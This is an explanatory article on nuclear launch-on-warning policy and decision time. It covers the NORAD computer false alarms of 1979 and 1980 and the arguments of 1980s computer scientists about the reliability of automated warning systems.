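# Decision time in nuclear warning and AI-assisted warfare: from launch on warning to machine-speed war

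## What is launch on warning, and how many minutes does it leave?

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States and the Soviet Union both acquired the ability during the Cold War, and American war plans have included it since the late 1970s. Its military purpose is to launch missiles before an enemy can destroy them in their silos. But someone has to judge within minutes, from sensor data alone, whether the attack is real, and a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

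Decision time is the number of minutes that person has to judge and choose, after subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment, communication and the launch itself. Decision compression is the shortening of those minutes by faster weapons, faster computers or a policy that requires a quick answer.

### Missiles and sensors

An intercontinental ballistic missile fired from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators. Submarines can fire from much closer. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, gave 10 minutes or less for a missile from a submarine just off the American coast. (Carter, a physicist, later became defense secretary.)

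Satellites detect a launch first because their infrared sensors register the heat of the rocket motor shortly after lift-off. They give 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a land-based missile, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Radar cannot detect a missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon, so the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of large northern radars that entered service in the early 1960s, gave only about 15 minutes. A separate radar network of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning of launches from submarines near North America.

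By 1980 a newer type of radar, Pave Paws, covered the Atlantic and Pacific approaches to detect missiles launched from submarines. The equipment has changed again since then, but the sequence is almost the same. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction lists infrared satellites, radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, and other satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

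None of these instruments is reliable enough to justify starting a war by itself. As Hart and Goldwater explained, other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a missile's. Making the satellites less sensitive would risk missing real launches. Some early radars were worse. In a briefing paper described by the National Security Archive (2019), a White House analyst noted early in the Nixon administration that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

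The United States guards against false alarms with a rule called dual phenomenology. Officers treat a warning as a credible threat only when two independent sources that work on different physical principles agree, normally an infrared satellite and a radar. The satellite detects heat and the radar tracks solid objects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other. In a Cold War study of launch on warning, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems infinitesimal. Their reasoning holds when sensors misread natural events, but false data can also come from the computers that combine and relay the sensors' reports, as happened in 1979 and 1980. Officers then have to check the sensors directly to discover the error.

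The rule delays warning, because the radar detects the missile later than the satellite does. Strategic Command has not accepted this delay where flights are very short. Hayes found that, for missiles aimed at troops in a regional war, the 2011 instruction sets out a policy of "assured" warning, under which operators report as fast as they can and accept more false reports. Warning of an attack on North America has to meet the stricter standard, but according to the same instruction, adjustment can only change the rate of anomalous reports, not eliminate them.

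Sensor data then goes to command posts. In 1980 there were four, including NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the data were ambiguous or threatening, the duty officers at all four began a missile display conference, which lasted until NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If there was a possible threat, the next stage was a threat assessment conference, which included more senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military also took its first steps to protect its forces at this stage. Only the last stage, the missile attack conference, included the president. No missile attack conference had ever been held when Hart and Goldwater wrote.

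### Three ways to answer a warning

A government that believes a warning of nuclear attack can fire at once, which is launch on warning, or wait for the warheads to land and answer with whatever survives, which strategists call riding out the attack. A third term, launch under attack, mostly means the same thing as launch on warning. The Joint Chiefs defined it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after warning of an attack and before the first impact, which describes launch on warning equally well.

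Some people did distinguish "launch under attack" from "launch on warning." Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of these plans, told the National Security Archive that Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" for a response delayed until commanders had confirmation of an attack, but not until they had evidence of massive destruction. In 1975, analysts at the RAND Corporation wanted the decision to rest on an assessment of the attack, using better information than satellites alone could supply. They left open whether a president should wait for confirmed reports of explosions on American soil. Each of these approaches uses some of the available minutes to gather better evidence without extending the deadline, so critics have treated the two terms as one policy.

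### Why early launch looked attractive

American planners arrived at the idea of launch on warning largely because they feared for their missile silos. By 1970 they worried that the Soviet Union would put several accurate warheads on each of its large SS-9 missiles and so be able to destroy the Minuteman force, the main US land-based missiles, on the ground. Paul Nitze, a veteran official then negotiating arms limits with Moscow, saw three options: acquire the ability to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or move the missiles to sea. He thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, but also thought the United States might be forced into it.

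Harold Brown, who became defense secretary under President Jimmy Carter, considered the threat to launch on warning more valuable than actually doing so. Soviet planners would have less to gain from a first strike if they had to expect their warheads to hit empty silos. A launch-under-attack option for Minuteman missiles alone entered the US war plan on 1 October 1979, and US planners added bombers and submarine missiles during the 1980s.

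Command posts were the other weak point. The president's emergency aircraft is hard to attack once it is flying, but its crew needs several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and a submarine missile could reach the airfield within 10 minutes. The Office of Technology Assessment (1981), in *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)*, advised Congress that launch orders are short enough to send quickly even over slow radio links. But landlines and fixed command centres might not survive the first attack. Ashton Carter summed up the resulting pressure as "use 'em or lose 'em": a leader who expects to lose the missiles, or the means of ordering their launch, has a reason to hurry.

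Officials disputed this logic from the start. A witness recalled Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived. According to a 1978 Pentagon study, a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but as a matter of policy no president should have to.

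How much a country loses by waiting depends on the weapon. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon, observed that submarines on patrol are very hard to find and that bombers can leave their bases on warning without attacking anyone. Silo missiles are the exception, because the United States cannot move them even when it sees an attack coming. A small strike would still leave hundreds of them intact. Chambers and colleagues concluded that the pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which they thought extremely unlikely.

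### The time budget

For a president who does want the silo missiles away before the warheads land, the minutes follow from a subtraction:

*decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + transmission + launch)*

A land-based missile takes 30 minutes to reach its target, according to Hart and Goldwater. The National Security Archive puts the warning from the northern radars at 15 minutes, so detection under the two-sensor rule uses up about 15 of the 30. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision, so sending the order and launching the missiles together take about seven minutes.

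*30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes*

Assessment and conference also have to fit within those eight minutes. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, expected the president to have three to seven minutes to decide, according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff. That would leave one to five minutes for assessment and conference, which is very little time for officers who must first rule out a fault in their own equipment.

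The eight-minute estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would gain 10 to 15 minutes but lose the main protection against a sensor error. Slower launch procedures would reduce the eight minutes to zero if, as the McDonnell Douglas analysts assumed, it took four minutes to decode and transmit the order and another 11 for the crews to carry it out. Blair, who had served on a launch crew in the early 1970s, considered the 11-minute figure out of date and said that a launch took three minutes at most. Later descriptions are closer to Blair's. The National Park Service says that the crew at a Minuteman control centre would finish in under five minutes, and an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks gives five minutes as the planners' minimum for the launch sequence.

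Outside estimates of the president's own decision time also differ. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Blair's figure, reported by The Japan Times (2017), was at most 10 minutes, and Brzezinski's range lies between the two. Much of the gap between Lewis's and Blair's figures probably comes from how long each allows for checking the warning, a step with no fixed length.

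Ashton Carter puts the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at 10 minutes. The radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning, so detection took at least three of those 10 minutes. Transmission and launch still take seven minutes.

*10 − 3 − 7 = 0 minutes*

That is the favourable case, before any time is spent on assessment. With the shortest radar warning, the result is minus four minutes. Instant detection by satellite would leave three minutes for assessment, conference and decision combined. Pentagon analysts reached a similar result in 1981. In one of their scenarios, only 3.5 minutes passed between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the attacks on command posts and communications. They found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

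The zero needs qualifying, because Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy silos. Most of the Minuteman force would have survived the first 10 minutes, though Washington, the airfields and the radio stations might have been destroyed. Ashton Carter estimated that in an attack with both submarine and land-based missiles, the submarine warheads would explode some 10 to 20 minutes before the warheads that could destroy silos arrived. The launch order would then have to go out before the people and equipment needed to give it were lost, so Brzezinski's figure of three to seven minutes seems too high.

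### Postures today

The United States keeps the option to launch on warning but officially says it does not rely on it. Chambers and colleagues traced that policy across several administrations. A directive that President Ronald Reagan signed in the early 1980s has much the same wording, but also aimed to leave Soviet planners unsure what America would do. Chambers and colleagues advised the Pentagon to keep the option and to prepare presidents' advisers better for using it. They also warned that advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons may shorten the time available, because existing sensors might not give timely warning of them.

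The number of weapons ready to launch is known only from outside estimates, which go out of date. Von Hippel (2012) estimated in *Murphy's Law and the doomsday machine* that the United States and Russia each had roughly 1,000 warheads on missiles that could be launched with about 15 minutes of warning.

Russia's posture is harder to establish. Soviet planners at first considered their warning systems too poor for a quick launch, but Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive reads President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting a policy of counterstrike on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has disputed that the Soviet Union ever had such a posture and questioned whether Russia does.

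China is the newcomer to launch on warning. A Pentagon report of 23 December 2025 described a Chinese posture of "early warning counterstrike", in which sensors detect incoming missiles and China fires back before the first of them can explode. This is a US government estimate, not a Chinese declaration. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, compared the risks with those of the Soviet and American false alarms: a bad signal, a technical fault or a misreading of data, with little time to notice the error.

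## What happened at NORAD in 1979 and 1980?

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American officers held four threat assessment conferences, the emergency calls that come one step before the president joins. A radar report caused one, and a Soviet missile exercise caused another. The other two, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, began when faults in NORAD's computers produced false reports of large numbers of Soviet missiles.

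### Who received which data

The four command posts did not all receive the same information. NORAD's post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received reports from every sensor. Hart and Goldwater explained that the other three received raw data only from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars. These were the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. For everything else, including the northern radars, they relied on messages that NORAD's computers had processed. A duty officer at SAC could therefore compare a display fed directly by sensors with one fed by NORAD.

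Most warnings went no further than a missile display conference among duty officers. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 concerned detections that might have threatened North America. The usual summary of 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, with fewer than 100 on possible threats, fits 1979 but is too low for 1980. Every routine conference began with a sensor detecting something physical or with a change to the sensors themselves. False data from a computer or communications device was a separate problem that NORAD officers thought occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

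Under White House rules of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference as soon as NORAD expressed medium or high confidence that an attack was under way. The national security adviser then joined the call, and the senior person on the line could ask for the president.

Colonel William Odom, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant, took part in one of these conferences at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. He described it to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). (The SIOP was the nuclear war plan.) One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, Harold Brown, but no second radar confirmed the track and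 the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to listen to NORAD repeating its confidence while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". He wrote that he could have connected the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

Hart and Goldwater attributed this alarm to a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the call, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that further investigation had made a falling object look less likely. The March 1980 conference is easier to explain. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

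### The test data of 9 November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was still testing software on its new computer system, the 427M, while also using the system for real warnings. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack passed from the test into the live display, and the computers automatically sent it to the other command centres. The National Security Archive, in a later document release, gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400.

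Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, sent Brzezinski the fullest early account, a report by Brown to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, and a Pentagon officer convened a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. According to Brown, the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

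By then they had begun to react. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president or the defense secretary on board. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had a reason to play the incident down, but he was writing within two weeks of it and freely admitted the mistaken take-offs, so his account is probably more reliable.

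The accounts also conflict on timing. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data was on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack. A headline on the National Security Archive's release says that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack *was* under way. Brown's account supports the Foundation's version.

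NORAD never established whether someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, as newspapers reported. After four months of tests, its commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its officers told Senator Hart that the request had failed for lack of funds.

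### Brezhnev's protest

The Soviets learned of the alert from the American press, if their intelligence services had not already noticed it. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown about the alert while it was happening.

American officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the opening of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. He feared that the Soviet Union would use the incident to turn Western opinion against new NATO missiles in Europe, which the allies were to decide on the next month. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev's worry was reasonable. In a memo of 16 November (State Department,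 1979), he wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. He pointed out that Americans would also be concerned if they learned of a similar Soviet alert.

Odom's side won, and in December a mid-level American official handed the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Soviet diplomats answered that their concern had been "profound and natural".

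### Three false alarms in ten days

The next series began on 28 May 1980. For six seconds SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and at nearly the same time the screen at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. The display was so brief that nobody acted on it, but NORAD's technicians started to investigate.

On 3 June the false data lasted much longer. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a research website, has reconstructed the night from declassified papers, chiefly Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD chronology (National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*). The times below are Eastern Daylight Time and may be off by a minute, because Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at 2:26.

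| Time (a.m.) | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC changes its posture, probably the order to stop engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
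| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference; soon afterwards a screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
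| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The bomber crews started their engines even though the sensors were detecting nothing, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack. SAC no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air as it had in the 1950s and 1960s. With submarine missiles possibly minutes away, it had to start preparing its bombers before anyone knew whether the warning was real, and an order to start engines was easy to reverse.

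The upgrade at 2:49 is harder to understand. NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier, and Hart and Goldwater reported that every command post was already convinced of this. They explained that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* calls this explanation too generous and sees no good reason for holding either conference. The larger conference also set off its own precautions, including the launch of Pacific Command's aircraft.

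Accounts differ on whether that aircraft left before or after NORAD's formal denial. The NORAD chronology puts the take-off at 2:51, three minutes before the denial, but Hart and Goldwater put it afterwards. According to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive, the aircraft needed seven minutes to get airborne, so 2:51 could be when the crew received the order, which may reconcile the accounts. At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off. A senior officer held it there because the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

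Over the next three days NORAD installed software to catch the error, then restored its computers to their 3 June configuration and tried to reproduce it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, and the new software did not stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and Fort Ritchie's 2,020. Two minutes later SAC again ordered crews to start engines, and the Pentagon opened a missile display conference. NORAD formally denied an attack after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display. The president's command post did not move this time, as Odom reported in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

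*Second false 'alert'*, an NZPA-Reuter report, quotes officials as saying that both June alerts lasted three minutes before other information showed them to be false. Officers took roughly that long to recognise the error, but the incidents lasted 33 and 17 minutes from the first false display to the end of SAC's alert.

### A message full of zeros

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put each message into the right form for transmission. When one of its chips failed, the multiplexer began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 became 002 or 200.

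The error arose after NORAD's main computers had finished analysing the sensor data. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they stayed correct, but NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. The 2s appeared in different places in each message, so the other command posts saw attacks of different sizes at different times.

Pentagon engineers were fairly sure that a 46-cent chip was at fault, but they could not confirm it completely. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* adds that stray 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles falsely reported on 28 May or the six on 6 June.

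According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had three reasons to distrust the June data: no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the displays differed between command posts. The November test data had been more convincing because it simulated a complete attack and appeared at several command posts at once. Officers' only reason to doubt it was that it contradicted the sensors, which fortunately were working.

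### The call that woke Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms is also the least certain. Brzezinski told Robert Gates, who repeated it in his memoirs, that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

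In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Inter Press Service, 2019), an early version of Kimball's essay, gave the same date. In March 2020, after the Archive had released more documents, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980 but kept the explanation about test software, which applies to the November 1979 incident.

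The hour fits 3 June, and 2,200 is close to the 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen that night. But the White House normally joined only at the level of a threat assessment conference. If Odom first heard of the alarm then, he would have had to make all three calls between 2:49 and about 2:54, when the Pentagon already believed the data were false. In a note in the 2020 release, Odom wrote of the conference, "I monitored the call last night", followed by "eerie". He is unlikely to have written that to Brzezinski if he had woken him three times during the call. Brzezinski may have merged several incidents in memory, perhaps including Odom's own call at 4 a.m. in October 1979. The story is weak evidence that anyone came within a minute of recommending nuclear retaliation.

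### "Human safeguards"

Brown's private and public statements in June 1980 differed in tone. On 7 June he told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. He wrote that officials should be "brutally honest internally" but make the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

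Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested answers to questions about the incidents. He argued that missiles arrive so quickly that only a partly automated system can combine the data in time, and that such a system will sometimes produce misleading information. The Pentagon had therefore included "human safeguards". Brown was confident that the people in this role would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and saw "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

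The record supports Brown on these alarms, since no bomber took off and nobody asked the president for a decision. But each time, the officers could check working sensors that showed nothing, and no crisis made an attack seem likely. A few successes under those conditions cannot justify a promise about every possible false alert. Brown himself warned Carter that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert.

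Odom drew a different conclusion. In a memo to Brzezinski that June, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he asked for an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problem alone. He compared the nuclear war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wrote that the United States should be able to survive a large attack and respond when the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

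### Findings and repairs

Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980 that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. People had correctly judged the false information that the machines produced. But the senators were worried by the "air of confusion" afterwards. They doubted that officers busy tracing stray data could have coped if a real attack had followed, or that anyone could write a checklist for every situation.

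The senators also criticised how the Air Force ran the system. Separate commands managed the sensors, the communications and the development of new equipment, while NORAD's staff interpreted the results. The same purchasing rules applied to missile-warning computers and payroll computers. The senators wanted faster purchasing and one commander to manage the equipment, but they advised keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is real separate from those who respond to it.

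The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, disagreed about the purchasing rules. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed the false alerts on faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. The wider troubles of the 427M came from divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were too weak for NORAD's work. The auditors wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", which is hard to reconcile with the senators' calm verdict. They also listed a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June, but this is probably a mistake, because Odom put the incident below that level in his memo that day and the senators counted only four.

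NORAD addressed both causes. It built a separate test centre in Colorado Springs for $16 million to keep simulated attacks off the live system. It also replaced the test message with one that did not resemble an attack warning, added checks for transmission errors and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. The command posts kept a telephone line open so that officers could quickly warn one another of false data.

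The change at SAC mattered most for decision time. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The Joint Chiefs also told commanders not to raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless the sensors confirmed them. These checks took away some of the bombers' time to escape, but they prevented a fault in NORAD's transmitter from triggering a bomber alert by itself. The exact wording of the procedures is still secret because the US government withheld the passage explaining them when it declassified the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) in January 2025.

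Five years after the alarms, Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false reports had not stopped. NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently, so officers could receive conflicting assessments of the same sensor readings. The Air Force had known of these differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them. The Pentagon, which had promised new computers by 1987, now expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

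## What did computer scientists of the 1980s warn about?

NORAD's repairs did not satisfy a group of computer scientists who thought launch on warning was as dangerous as the equipment. Most of them accepted that nuclear forces needed computers, but they objected that the policy would leave people too little time to notice when the computers were wrong.

Alan Borning, of the University of Washington, made this case most fully in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), which covered all four premises below. Other writers concentrated on one or two.

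1. Missiles arrive so quickly that no nuclear power can run its warning system without computers. Borning argued this, as Harold Brown had after the alarms of 1980.
2. Complex computer systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Borning gathered examples. Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay for the British group Computing and Social Responsibility, argued that no designer can prevent such failures.
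3. When a computer fails in this way, people are the remaining safeguard. Senators Hart and Goldwater had reached this conclusion in 1980, and the critics agreed.
4. Launch on warning removes the time in which people can act as a safeguard. Virginia Schaefer (1981), in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article for the magazine Science for the People, made this point about the president. Clifford Johnson took it to court in 1984.

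A country relying on launch on warning could therefore start a nuclear war over an error that someone would have caught with more time.

The critics disagreed about how likely such a war was, and the premises do not establish it. Johnson alleged a "substantial probability" of accidental war. Borning thought a single computer fault or operator's mistake was probably not a main risk. He worried more about several things going wrong together, such as a computer failure during an international crisis when each side's alerts were already alarming the other.

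### Why computers fail

Borning listed six sources of failure: incomplete specifications, broken hardware, badly designed hardware, mistakes in designing software, mistakes in writing it, and human error in operation or maintenance. Broken hardware is the easiest to deal with because engineers can add spare components, but spares also make a system more complicated. The first space shuttle, for example, had four main computers running the same software and a fifth as a backup. A programmer's correction to an earlier timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when the crew switched them on. They failed to synchronise just before the first launch, which delayed it.

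Backup systems also give less protection than they seem to when one event can disable them all. In 1975 a fire in a single cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama knocked out many safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. Borning concluded that people should distrust very low estimates of failure that assume systems fail independently. The McDonnell Douglas estimate of the chance of matching false alarms from a satellite and a radar made this assumption. Borning agreed that the chance was very small, but only under normal circumstances.

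The hardest problem is writing the specification, which describes what a system should do in each situation. On 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon. The radar worked and the computer followed its instructions, but nobody had thought about the moon when writing them. Borning pointed out that even a mathematical proof that the program matched its specification would not have prevented the false alarm.

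Engineers usually discover such omissions by using a system for a long time. They found the one involving the moon quickly because the moon rises often. But nobody can safely put American and Soviet forces on high alert together to test their warning systems, and a mistaken warning would be most dangerous during a crisis.

Thompson took the title of his essay from the same false alarm. He argued that a system with reliable hardware and software that met its specification could still do the wrong thing. A billing program might correctly subtract the units a customer has paid for from the units used, then send a bill for £0.00 because its designer forgot about customers who owed nothing. In Thompson's account of the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, the computers controlling the power grid also worked as specified, but the specification had not covered the combination of generator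 faults that occurred.

Thompson thought automatic decisions were unacceptable where designers could not list every situation in advance and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Launch on warning met both conditions. A company can apologise for a silly bill and correct the program, but nobody could undo a mistaken nuclear launch. Thompson wrote that reliable automatic systems for launch on warning were impossible, "not in five years, not ever".

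Thompson's argument is strong against letting a computer fire missiles by itself, but American plans left the order to the president. It is weaker against a computer that only advises, a use Thompson accepted. He observed that people already checked the decisions of all complex expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's rules. His argument also does not show that people make fewer mistakes than computers, because people too can face situations they never imagined.

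John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI research at Stanford, made a related complaint in a message that Neumann (1985) reprinted in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an email digest. He said the new forum was considering the risks of using computers but not the risks of doing without them. His complaint is a fair general warning, but it does not refute Borning, who thought nuclear forces could not be run without computers. Borning worried that the computers of his day lacked common sense and usually gave no sign when a situation was beyond them. Somebody therefore needed time to compare their output with other evidence.

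### What the official reply proves

Officials replied that people had caught every error, and the critics mostly agreed. Schaefer wrote that officers had discovered the November 1979 error before anyone took an irreversible step. Borning judged that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles, because officers had enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning and because they needed an independent system to confirm an attack.

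Officers have recognised false warnings of attack in peacetime, but this would be harder in a crisis, when they might have good reason to expect an attack. Borning expected officers to be less willing to blame a computer during great tension or a conventional war, and he thought hurried leaders would make worse decisions.

The record also covered only American systems. Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced similar alarms. At a news conference in June 1980, an assistant defense secretary, Thomas Ross, would not say whether the United States knew of any. Borning took the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner, more than two hours after it entered Soviet airspace, as a sign of problems in Soviet command and control. That is weak evidence about missile warning, but the American record of catching errors did not show that the Soviets would catch theirs.

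Above all, the reply does not defend launch on warning. Officers caught the errors because they had time, and the critics objected to a policy that would take the time away. According to Thompson, the officer in command in 1960 needed 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the moonrise warning was false. Officers needed less than six minutes in November 1979 and about three in June 1980. If a president had to launch before Soviet land-based missiles arrived, there would be about eight minutes for assessment, conference and decision together:

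*8 − 6 = 2 minutes left after a check like that of 1979*

*8 − 3 = 5 minutes left after a check like that of June 1980*

A check as long as the one in 1960 would have ended 7 to 12 minutes after the deadline. There would not have been enough time for any of the three checks if a submarine had launched the missile from close to the coast.

Europe had even less time than the United States. Thompson wrote that both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had installed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and that this increased the pressure to automate decisions. Borning wrote that the Soviet Union would have 12 minutes or less after the launch of a Pershing II, the new American missile in West Germany. Submarine missiles had been able to reach Soviet territory as quickly since the 1960s, but they were much less accurate. Soviet officials threatened to adopt launch on warning in response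 to the Pershings, though their defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, denied in March 1983 that the Soviet Union was doing so.

### A veto without time to use it

Schaefer described launch on warning as a system that would leave the decision to machines and give the president, at most, a choice between yes and no. She thought this veto would be nearly useless because the president would have too little time to make a technically informed decision, let alone a politically informed one. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had made a similar objection in 1969, when he wrote of a "preprogrammed President". William Perry, who had recently left the Pentagon as its head of research, told the journal Science that launch on warning amounted to handing over the decision to start a third world war. Perry was enthusiastic about military electronics in general, so his objection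 probably did not come from a general distrust of computers.

But Schaefer exaggerated how automatic the system would be. The launch-under-attack option already in the war plan still required a presidential order. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, made a more accurate prediction. She expected officials to join warning and response into smoother procedures that would let missiles launch while an attack was under way, but she did not expect the system to be fully automatic. Under that arrangement, a person is still in charge but has only a few minutes to decide.

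Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, made the most careful defence of early launch. He proposed a system for use only if American submarines became vulnerable. If infrared satellites detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would launch with their warheads unarmed, and an encrypted command would arm the warheads in flight. Leaders would judge only whether a massive attack was happening, because they would have settled everything else in advance.

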